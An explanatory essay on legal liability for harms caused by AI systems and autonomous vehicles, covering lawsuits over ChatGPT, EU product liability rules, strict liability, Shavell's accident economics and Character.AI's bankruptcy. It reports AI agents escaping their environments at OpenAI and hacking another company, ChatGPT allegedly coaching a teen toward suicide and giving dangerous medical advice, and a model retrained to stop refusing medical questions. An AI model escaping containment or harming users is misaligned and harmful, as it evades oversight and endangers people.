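Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his suicide coach and cut him off from the people close to him (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026 a judge grouped their case with 11 others so one court could manage them together. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

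The plaintiffs who asked for coordination said that ChatGPT's design fostered dependency through its lasting memory of personal details, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. These are all design features, so the argument fits the distinction the judge drew in *Garcia*. In August 2026 the court was still appointing the lawyers who would lead the cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

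Other suits concern violence against third parties. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death case, while the state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, he wrote that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has asked another federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

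*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. A state can prove that a claim was misleading without proving that a chatbot is a product, but these suits are a poor way to get one person compensation for a broken hip. The group behind four more private suits filed the same day expects them to join the coordinated cases.

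Two recent complaints resemble the pharmacy example. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Both users were using OpenAI's own product, so neither court will have to divide the blame between a developer and a separate deployer.

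### What the contracts leave with the user

Developers' terms warn users that models make mistakes, and these warnings can help developers in court. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false output stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI replied that the journalist knew the output was false and that its terms said ChatGPT "is not fully reliable". A Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because of such warnings. A customer who sees only the pharmacy's logo may never have read the developer's warning, so it should carry less weight against her.

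Usage policies prohibit customers from using a model in certain ways. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policies have prohibited tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. If the developer of the pharmacy's model had the same rule, it could argue that the pharmacy had misused the model. It might also ask the pharmacy to reimburse it. OpenAI's 2023 business terms, for example, made customers cover claims arising from applications they built. OpenAI has also used its policies against users, arguing in its answer to the Raines' suit that Adam had broken its rules, including the ban on use by minors without a parent's consent.

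A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 set the limit at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Business contracts often set it at one year's fees. Under such a cap, if the pharmacy paid the developer $40,000 last year and a court awards the customer $900,000, the pharmacy could have to pay $860,000 itself, even if the model's error caused all the harm. The cap does not bind the customer, who has no contract with the developer, though the pharmacy's own terms may include a cap.

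Developers have offered customers more protection against copyright claims than against injury claims. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over a model's output. These indemnities typically exclude customers who switched off the filters or knew they were copying, and they seldom cover users of free chatbots. Such an indemnity would protect the pharmacy if the assistant reproduced pages of a drug handbook, but it would not cover the hip injury. Developers may treat the two risks differently because they can estimate copyright risk from their own training data, whereas injury risk depends on thousands of deployers they barely know. Customers' bargaining power probably also played a part.

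### The European Union's new rules

The customer's case is about to become easier in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Software counts as a product, even when people use it over the internet. According to the directive's introductory notes, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer.

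The pharmacy would probably be the manufacturer of the assistant, because it had the assistant built and put its name on it. The developer would be the manufacturer of a component. A court could hold either company liable for the whole loss and leave the two to divide it between themselves. Neither could use a contract to limit what it owed the customer. That rule protects only the injured person, so a cap in their contract could still limit what the pharmacy recovered from the developer.

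A manufacturer that controls a product's updates remains responsible for the product for longer. Manufacturers can ordinarily escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these remain within their control. The ability to supply updates counts as control, and the developer of a hosted model always has that ability. If an update in March causes the model to give unsafe advice about doses, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the model was safe in January.

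Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that time also includes the whole period in which the manufacturer keeps control of the product. A developer that learns of a danger after launch therefore cannot defend itself by saying it didn't know earlier. Releasing a better model does not by itself make the old one defective.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if there was an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules, which may come to include duties under the EU AI Act. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or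 a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

Under these rules, the court in *Benavides* could have presumed a defect because Tesla failed to disclose its crash data. A manufacturer's liability also does not shrink because a third party was partly to blame, so if the court had found a defect, Tesla would have owed the victims their whole loss instead of 33% of it. It would then have been up to Tesla to collect from McGee.

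The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so Moffatt's fare would not qualify. Information is also not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The pharmacy's lawyers would certainly cite that case, and the customer would reply that her schedule was produced by software, which is a product.

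A directive takes effect through national law, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the laws that implement this one. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Products already on the market stay under the old rules. For hosted models, this leaves open how much an update must change an old model before the law treats it as a new one.

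### Open-weight models

Now suppose the dosing advice came from an open-weight model. A man downloads it, retrains it to stop refusing medical questions, and runs it from home as a free helper on an epilepsy forum, under a username.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes its manufacturer. A modification is generally substantial if it changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and adds to the danger. Removing a model's caution about medicine might well qualify. The rule applies only to commercial activity, so a modifier who charged a subscription could be strictly liable, whereas a volunteer would face only an ordinary negligence claim. A modifier can also avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the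 modification did not affect. This is easier to prove for a car with new brakes than for a retrained model, where the changes may be spread through the whole file.

The original developer has better defences than it would for a hosted model. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A company that gives a model away to attract paying customers may not qualify, because supplying something free of charge can still be commercial. Some open-weight licences also restrict use too much to count as open source. Even without the exemption, the developer could argue that the defect arose from the man's retraining, after the model had left the developer's control. The claimant might answer that the developer can still publish updates, though it cannot make him install them. American manufacturers have a similar defence when someone substantially alters a product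 after sale.

The record of what happened is usually worse when someone runs a model at home than when a developer hosts it. The developer may have the conversation, the model version and the settings, subject to its policy on deleting data. A home user may have kept nothing, and a court cannot order the disclosure of a log that never existed. However, the downloaded file does not change, which helps claimants. An expert who obtains it, with the settings, can ask the same question again, while a developer may have altered or withdrawn a hosted version months before the trial.

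Even with good evidence, the customer must find someone who can pay. She would first have to identify the man behind the username, who probably has no insurance covering such a claim. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets her claim against its importer or authorised representative, and in some cases against a distributor that fails to name its own supplier within a month. These rules work for physical goods but are much less useful for a file that strangers copy from one website to another. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims with nobody to sue, but the directive does not require them to.

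### Strict liability for severe harms

Some scholars want developers to pay for the most serious harms whether or not they were careless. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat some work on advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that includes blasting with explosives. American courts generally reserve this category for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care.

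Events in 2026 have strengthened the argument for strict liability. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI in July, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not discover the incident for days. A company hacked in this way has no contract with the developer, and no user or deployer to blame. To win in negligence, it would have to identify a precaution that a careful laboratory would have taken. The developer could reply that nobody yet knows how to contain such systems reliably, but that would not be a defence under strict liability.

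The four advocacy groups that brought the November suit against five AI companies want an injunction, not damages, so the suit does not test the theory. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The main objection is that developers do not decide how people use their models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng raised it in 2024 against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that did not itself impose strict liability. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that manufacturers would stop making useful motors if the law made them liable for every harmful use. The argument is persuasive in the pharmacy case, because the pharmacy chose to put the assistant in front of patients and could have blocked questions about doses. It is much weaker in the case of the escaped agents, because they got out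 on their own, which a motor cannot do.

Opponents also point out that a developer receives only part of the value its model creates. If the model helps a thousand people recognise a stroke in time, the developer earns only their subscription fees. Making the developer pay for every injury the model causes could therefore keep a beneficial product off the market. Supporters can answer that the same is true of many useful but dangerous activities, such as quarrying, and that someone injured in a quarry explosion should not have to subsidise the quarry by bearing the loss.

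Strict liability would expose open-weight developers the most, because they cannot monitor or withdraw copies of their models and could be liable for years for what strangers do with them. Many would stop publishing their most capable models. Some supporters of strict liability would welcome this, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, but researchers who depend on open models would lose a great deal.

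A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 proposed a narrower rule. Developers would pay without proof of their own fault when their model injured someone who was not using it. This would apply only if a human who did the same thing would have been liable and no user had intended or could have foreseen it. The rule resembles treating a robotaxi company as the driver, and it avoids setting a threshold of deaths or dollars for severe harm. It would cover a company hacked by an escaped agent but not the pharmacy's customer, because she was using the assistant when it gave her the schedule.

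## How liability changes the incentive to invest in safety

A company that must pay for the injuries its machines cause has a reason to prevent them. For collisions between two driverless cars, strict liability may do no more for safety than no liability, even though it should give the company the strongest reason to prevent injuries, since the company pays however careful it was. The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell (2019) reached this result with a simple model in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*.

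### Why payments between car owners cancel out

Suppose Ann's car and Ben's car collide and each of them loses $25,000, for a total loss to society of $50,000. With no liability, each bears their own loss. Under strict liability, Ann pays for Ben's loss and Ben pays for Ann's, so each is still $25,000 worse off. Neither bears the full $50,000 under either rule, so both spend too little on safety and drive too much.

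In Shavell's example, Ann drives 10,000 miles a year and Ben 15,000, and 50 times a year their cars come close enough to collide. If 0.3% of these encounters end in a collision, they have 0.15 collisions a year, which is far too many for real drivers but keeps the arithmetic easy. If Ann bought a car costing $1,000 more, the rate would fall to 0.25%, preventing 0.025 collisions a year. That would save the two of them $1,250, so the better car is worth the extra money. But Ann would save only $625, so she buys the cheaper one. The same problem affects how much she drives. Another 1,000 miles adds 0.015 collisions, which cost the pair $750 but Ann only $375. If the extra trips are worth $500 to her, she will make them.

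Ann's expected number of collisions is kyŷq, where y is her mileage, ŷ is other people's mileage, k reflects how often their routes cross, and q is the probability that an encounter ends in a collision. If each party to a collision loses h, society's expected loss from her driving is 2kyŷqh, but she takes into account only her own share, kyŷqh.

Making manufacturers strictly liable gives the same result. Ann's manufacturer would pay Ben, and Ben's would pay Ann. In a competitive industry the manufacturer has to recover this money from its customers, and Shavell argues that it would charge by the mile, in Ann's case $375 per 1,000 miles. Ann no longer bears her own loss, but she pays for Ben's loss through the fee. The safer car would lower her fees by $625, which is still not enough to justify spending $1,000.

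A manufacturer would build the same car with or without the threat of lawsuits. If there is no liability, customers expect to bear their own losses and will pay extra for a car that protects them. Strict liability removes that demand and replaces it with equal legal pressure.

Shavell's remedy is to have damages go to the state. Ann would then bear her own $25,000 loss and pay $25,000 for Ben's, either directly or through her manufacturer's mileage fee. Because she faces the full $50,000, she buys the safer car. Another 1,000 miles in it would cost her $625, so she skips the extra trips that are worth only $500 to her. Together, Ann and Ben bear $100,000 for a collision that did $50,000 of harm. This does not make them too cautious, because they are strangers and each decides alone. If they chose their cars and mileage together, they would overspend on safety.

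Negligence does better in the model than ordinary strict liability. Suppose Ann's manufacturer has to pay Ben only if her car falls short of the proper safety level. With the cheaper car, Ann would pay $3,750 a year in mileage fees and expect $3,750 in losses of her own. With the safer car, she would pay the extra $1,000, expect losses of $3,125 and owe no fee. She buys the safer car but still drives too much, because nobody charges her for the remaining harm. Negligence also requires courts to know the proper safety level. Shavell doubts that judges could decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how thoroughly a manufacturer should test a new material. Under his rule, judges would not have to decide, because the company would gain from every precaution worth its cost, including those no court would think of.

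The model assumes that all cars are fully autonomous, that every accident involves exactly two of them, and that both parties lose the same amount. It also assumes that manufacturers compete and can track mileage, that buyers know how safe each car is, and that nobody rents. Shavell relaxes the assumption of equal losses and finds that the parties still bear half the harm on average, but liability can greatly change how much a particular party bears. If a driverless truck suffers $1,000 of damage and the car it hits suffers $49,000, the truck's owner bears $1,000 without liability and $49,000 with it. Strict liability would therefore matter a great deal to a trucking company, even though it does little for two similar cars.

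Under Shavell's rule, injured people would receive nothing from whoever hit them, and many lawyers and voters would reject it for that reason alone. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves against injury and damage, and that this costs less than compensating them through lawsuits. This answer works better for minor property damage than for severe injuries. Health insurance pays hospital bills but doesn't replace decades of lost wages, and more than 25 million Americans have no health insurance. The state could not pass the money on to victims, because if Ann knew that the state would cover her own loss, she would again face only $25,000 per collision. Insurance she bought herself would not have this effect, as long as the insurer charged her more for extra miles and less for a safer car.

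The rule also gives people a reason to hide accidents. If Ann and Ben both keep quiet, they save the $50,000 they would owe the state. Shavell expects electronic records to solve this problem for autonomous vehicles, provided the state requires access to the records. That requirement would matter most when both cars belong to one fleet, because a single company would then hold all the records.

### When one fleet has much of the traffic

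Shavell's arithmetic can be extended to fleets, though his paper does not do so. Suppose a company runs a share s of the traffic and bears the losses of its own vehicles and riders. When one of its cars collides with another vehicle, there is a probability s that the company owns that vehicle too. If it does, the company bears both losses, or $50,000. Otherwise it bears $25,000, as Ann did. The company therefore bears an average of $25,000 × (1 + s) per collision, under either no liability or ordinary strict liability.

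| Fleet's share of traffic | Average cost to the fleet per collision | Fleet's saving from the $1,000 safety upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | $25,000 | $625 |
| 0.4 | $35,000 | $875 |
| 0.6 | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $1,250 |

The upgrade is worth buying whatever the fleet's share of traffic, but the fleet breaks even on it only at a 60% share. No robotaxi company is close to that. Californians drive roughly 330 billion miles a year. If Waymo's 1.5 million monthly rides in the state average six miles, they make up about 0.03% of the total, which would add about $8 to the $25,000. The local share is what matters, and Waymo's is much higher in central San Francisco, but it would still be far below 60%.

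The calculation also requires the company to bear its riders' losses, whether through liability, a contract or lower fares. Fares alone are unlikely to make the company bear them, since few people compare crash rates before they call a taxi.

Shavell's remedy would also lead a company with a large fleet to overspend on safety, just as Ann and Ben would if they decided together. If two of the company's cars collided, it would bear $50,000 in losses and owe the state another $50,000. The state could avoid this by charging the company only for harm to vehicles outside the fleet.

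Strict liability can give a large manufacturer the incentive to invest in safety that it would otherwise lose by selling its cars instead of operating them. Suppose Tesla's Cybercabs made up 40% of traffic but belonged to individual owners, who bore their own losses. A collision between two of them would cost Tesla nothing directly, though it might hurt future sales. If the law made Tesla strictly liable for the harm its cars did to other vehicles, Tesla would bear an average of $35,000 per collision, the same as a fleet operator with that share of traffic.

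Research on car insurers supports the idea that a company with a larger market share bears more of the harm its customers cause. *Regulation of road accident externalities when insurance companies have market power* (Dementyeva, Koster and Verhoef, 2013) models a market in which every extra mile driven raises the risk for everyone else. An insurer has a reason to charge its customers for the risk they create for one another, because it pays for those collisions and customers will pay less to drive on dangerous roads. It ignores the risk they create for other insurers' customers. A monopolist therefore takes all of this harm into account, an insurer with half the market takes half of it into account, and a very small insurer almost none. *Miles, Speed and Technology* (Dementyeva and Verhoef, 2015) extends the model to drivers' speed and safety equipment, and competing insurers again take only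 part of the harm into account.

One giant fleet is not necessarily best, because a monopolist can also overcharge. In Dementyeva and colleagues' numerical example, a market with one or two insurers did worse than perfect competition because high premiums kept too many people from driving. A market of 13 insurers did best, achieving about 96% of the possible improvement over perfect competition. Each of 13 equal insurers takes into account only about 8% of the harm its customers do to others, so most of the improvement must have come from the mark-up on premiums, which happened to discourage roughly the right amount of driving. A mark-up on robotaxi fares would reduce the number of trips but would not make the cars safer, and some of the people it priced out would drive themselves instead. Competition may also affect safety by putting pressure on costs, an effect the model leaves out.

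A fleet's share of traffic does not affect its incentive to protect pedestrians, who account for about 18% of American road deaths. Without liability, a company whose robotaxi does $500,000 of harm to someone crossing the street bears none of that loss, whether it runs 1% of the traffic or all of it. Ordinary liability works here because payments go only from the company to the pedestrian and cannot cancel out. Shavell accepts that strict liability, with a defence against careless victims, may give tolerably good incentives when one side does the harm and the other suffers it. A permit condition that made operators pay for every crash would therefore do more for the safety of pedestrians than for that of people in other cars.

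Hosted AI models are usually closer to the pedestrian case. When the pharmacy's assistant gave its customer a dangerous schedule, she broke her hip and the developer lost nothing. Hardly anyone using a chatbot knows how often it gives harmful advice, so few customers would pay less for a dangerous one. The argument that strict liability cancels itself out therefore doesn't justify exempting AI developers.

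### Companies that cannot pay

Liability gives a company little reason to be careful if the company could not pay the damages. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and Shavell analysed the problem in a 1986 article.

Suppose a company has $10 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. A precaution costing $400,000 a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth the money. But the company can lose only its $10 million, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by just $50,000 a year, and it doesn't take the precaution.

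The company also has little reason to make the accident less severe. An emergency shutdown that limited the damage to $30 million would spare the victims $70 million, but the company would be bankrupt either way. It may even stay in a business whose expected harm exceeds its earnings. If the work earns $600,000 a year before accidents and causes $1 million a year in expected harm, the company still expects a $500,000 profit, because it subtracts only $100,000 for the risk to its own assets.

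Owners can create this situation on purpose. In 1962 a New York taxi severely injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky. The taxi belonged to a company that had two cabs and carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance on each. Its shareholder, Carlton, allegedly had ten such companies, which shared financing, repairs, employees and garages. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court held that these allegations did not make Carlton personally liable. They might make the other nine companies liable, but to hold Carlton liable, Walkovszky would have to show that Carlton was really running the business for himself. The majority reasoned that if the insurance minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. In dissent, Judge Keating wrote that the companies had deliberately been given too little capital, and noted that creditors could not seize even their valuable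 taxi licences. Walkovszky later amended his complaint, and the courts let the case proceed.

Carlton kept control of all 20 cabs while dividing up the money that a victim could claim. Selling Cybercabs to individual buyers has a similar effect, whatever Tesla's reasons. Tesla would control every car, and the owners would have thousands of separate insurance policies, many of them small. But a victim can also sue Tesla over a defect, whereas Walkovszky had no such claim against Carlton.

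In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to dangerous substances. Such substances can take decades to cause disease, and a small firm that handles them may no longer exist when its workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

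The exact figure is uncertain because small firms often have weaker unions and attract less attention from regulators, so hazardous work might have moved to them even without the threat of lawsuits. The finding also applies less well to road crashes, where victims usually know at once that someone has hurt them. It could apply better to AI if a developer's mistake causes harm that takes years to discover.

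### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose chatbot Megan Garcia blamed for her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that several families had sued the company and that its chief executive attributed its troubles to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

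In early December, Character.ai chose a buyer for its app, brand and AI models, for over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for some legal claims the company owns. Both sales still need court approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of the app's price is cash and that the company still faces private lawsuits and government investigations.

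Character.AI is asking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the new owner can run the same chatbots without paying for most of the harm they did before the sale. Families with unpaid claims would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, any insurance the company has, and other defendants such as Google. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid before ordinary claims. The proceeds may also run out quickly, since the company was losing $8–9 million a month in August, according to 404 Media figures repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

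According to bankruptcy filings reported by Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, legal costs contributed to the company's failure, but the business was unsustainable even without them. In 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion and it had good reason to worry about a large judgment, so having little to lose is too simple an explanation for any neglect of safety. Setzer died in February 2024, two and a half years before the bankruptcy. A company can therefore have enough money to pay damages when it causes harm, but too little by the time the victims try to collect.

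In August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in a deal that The Wall Street Journal put at $2.7 billion. Much of that money went to shareholders, who generally do not have to return such money to people who later win claims against the company, unless the payment was fraudulent or left the company unable to pay its debts.

### Insurance, reserves and guarantees

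Governments can require a company to show in advance that it can pay, usually by making it buy insurance. Suppose the company with $10 million has to insure against the whole $100 million loss. An insurer that only covered its expected costs would charge $1 million a year, or $500,000 if the company took the $400,000 precaution, so the company would now save money by taking it.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the company has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because it no longer risks its own $10 million. The cover also has to match the possible harm. If the law required only $5 million of cover, the victims of the $100 million accident could collect at most $15 million, even if the company kept all its assets.

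Insurers have begun to measure driving directly. Dementyeva and Verhoef cite one trial in which basing premiums on how people drove produced a modest but significant reduction in speeding by young drivers. In another trial they cite, drivers also slowed down when offered a financial reward and given speed warnings in the car, but the effect faded. Fleets should be easier to monitor, since an insurer can examine one driving system and its crash record instead of thousands of motorists. The insurer can also require a safety measure as a condition of cover, such as keeping the cars off icy roads.

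AI models are harder to insure because insurers have little history from which to set a price. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. If the law requires insurance that nobody sells, it effectively bans the activity. That may be appropriate for a very dangerous activity, but a legislature ought to make that choice openly instead of leaving it to insurers.

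A company that self-insures pays every claim from its own money, so it has an incentive to prevent harm, and no outsider has to judge its precautions. But self-insurance suits only companies that are rich compared with the harm they could do, and Character.AI's decline shows why checking a company's accounts once is not enough. A regulator would have to repeat the check every few months or make the company put money into a trust reserved for claims. A start-up might be unable to set aside $100 million.

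A parent-company guarantee makes the parent pay when its subsidiary cannot. Alphabet, for example, does not automatically owe Waymo's debts, because the law treats a subsidiary as a separate company. A guarantee would remove that protection for crash claims. It would also have defeated Carlton's arrangement if he had needed to sign one to get his taxi licences. A parent can often enforce precautions better than an insurer can, because it appoints the subsidiary's managers and can see its records. But many start-ups have no parent, and a parent may itself fail or sell the subsidiary. Victims must also have the right to enforce the guarantee themselves.

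American rules for hazardous-waste sites already combine these methods. A site's operator must show that it can pay at least $1 million for a sudden accident. It can use insurance, a trust fund, a test of its finances or a guarantee from its parent company. Regulators could give robotaxi companies a similar choice, with a much higher minimum that rises with fleet size. For AI developers, the amount is hard to choose. An accident that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would exhaust nearly any insurer or parent company, so regulators would have to require the precautions directly.

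### When the owner is harder to collect from

Crash victims can usually collect less from a private motorist than from a robotaxi company. About one American driver in seven has no insurance, and many others carry only the legal minimum. A judgment above the policy limit may be worth little, because the law often protects a debtor's home and part of their wages. Bankruptcy can also cancel most debts from careless driving, though not those for injuries or deaths caused by drunk driving.

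A fleet has less of an advantage when one fault affects many cars at once. Suppose a software error injures 20 people, each of whom loses $2 million. If the cars belong to one company with $10 million and no insurance, the victims can recover a quarter of their losses. If the cars belong to 20 owners who each have a $50,000 policy and nothing else, and the victims cannot prove a defect, they can recover only 2.5%. The victims would recover more from the owners than from the company if each owner had more than $500,000 of cover, but most owners have less.

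Poor or uninsured drivers still have reasons to be careful. They can lose their licence, go to prison or die in the crash. A private pilot faces the same risks and may also lose a valuable aircraft. The man who retrained an open-weight model and ran it on an epilepsy forum had much less at stake. Its advice put him in no physical danger, and a victim would struggle to find him or collect damages from him. The threat of a lawsuit would give someone like him very little reason to test the model before letting strangers rely on it.

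## Dividing responsibility between the developer and the operator

A robotaxi can crash because its software misjudges a gap in traffic, or because nobody at the depot noticed a loose sensor. If one firm writes the software and another runs the depot, each can make a crash less likely. But neither sees everything the other does, and each may get only part of the benefit of its own care.

### Why splitting the loss fails

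Suppose a fleet's crashes cost $10 million a year. The developer could spend $600,000 on software that detects failing sensors, which would prevent $1 million of those losses. The operator could spend $600,000 on more thorough inspections, which would prevent a different $1 million. Both measures are worth the money.

Now suppose the firms' contract splits every loss 50/50. The developer's precaution would save it only $500,000, $100,000 less than the cost, so the developer doesn't take it. The operator makes the same calculation, and each firm pays $5 million in losses. If both had acted, each would have paid $4 million in losses and $600,000 for its precaution, or $4.6 million in all. Both may know this and still hold back, because each is $100,000 better off not spending, whatever the other does.

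No other split would get both firms to act, because each needs to bear at least 60% of the losses before its own measure pays for itself, and they cannot both bear 60%. At 70/30, only the developer acts. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982. When partners cannot observe each other's effort and divide the whole result among themselves, no division gives all of them the right incentive.

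The law could make each firm bear the whole loss, with the surplus going to the state, as in Shavell's proposal for car owners, but the developer and the operator would then share a reason to hide crashes. Alternatively, one firm could both develop and operate the cars, as Waymo does in San Francisco. The contract between the two firms could also require the inspections, which works if the developer can check that they took place.

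Each firm is more tempted to rely on the other when either firm's precaution alone would be enough. An operator that expects the software to detect a faulty sensor may inspect less carefully, while the developer may have designed the software assuming that every sensor leaves the depot in working order.

### Waymo, Uber and the depot

When Waymo and Uber announced their service in Austin and Atlanta, Uber took on the cleaning, repair and depot work, and Waymo kept responsibility for testing and operating the driving system, according to Business Wire's *Uber and Waymo Expand Partnership to Bring Autonomous Ride Hailing*. In Austin a third firm, Avomo, cleans, maintains, inspects and charges the cars, according to Fox Business' *Uber offering driverless rides in major Texas city*.

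Waymo accepts liability for how its system drives in every market, so it bears most of the cost of a crash unless its private contracts pass some of it on. This resembles a 100/0 split, in which the developer has a strong incentive to improve its software and the depot has little direct stake in safety. Waymo therefore has to use contracts and its own checks to make sure the depot does good work. Tyre tread is easy to measure, but it is harder to know whether a mechanic properly inspected a sensor bracket after the car hit a kerb.

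Uber can't judge whether Waymo tested its latest software adequately, but it has less need to, because Waymo pays if the software fails. This arrangement is therefore better than an even split. It works less well when a crash has a mechanical cause. If worn brakes lengthen a stop, for example, Waymo could say that its system drove correctly and the depot was at fault.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX, with its larger engines, would handle like earlier 737s.

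Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Late in development, it made the system about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a financial reason to keep training requirements light.

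An airline trains its own pilots, but Lion Air could not train them to recognise MCAS because it did not know the system existed. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that a crew would treat an MCAS failure like a familiar fault in the trim, the mechanism that holds the nose up or down, and respond within seconds. It relied on the operator to take a precaution while withholding the information the operator needed to take it. A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when sensors disagreed also worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

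Lion Air's staff also failed to pass on what they knew. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew stopped the nose-down movements by cutting power to the trim motor. They did not record this in the logbook, and the next crew took off without knowing about it. Indonesian investigators found that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and they could not confirm that Lion Air's mechanics had tested it properly after installing it.

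An operator that knows about a design fault may still be unable to compensate for it. By March 2019 airlines knew about MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the trim motor, as Boeing had advised, but they could not move the trim by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Bargaining over an AI model

With hosted AI, knowledge is split between the developer and the operator in much the same way. The pharmacy whose assistant gave a customer a dangerous dosing schedule knows that some of its customers have epilepsy, and it knows what else they ask about. The developer knows how it trained the model, how the model performed in tests and when a new version is due. The pharmacy can try a hundred dosing questions on the assistant and get good answers, but it still won't know whether a differently worded question would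 get a bad one. The developer can test the model on medical questions, but it may not know that a pharmacy is offering it to patients.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the business relationship behind such products. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for one field. They first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then brings the model to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to adopt it and how much to improve it. In one example, they agree on an 80/20 split, the generalist brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If that earns 25 in revenue, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, before each pays its own costs.

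The specialist may contribute its own work, free-ride by selling the model as it is, or abstain. Because it can abstain, it is assured a share of the revenue even when the two firms' costs are very different.

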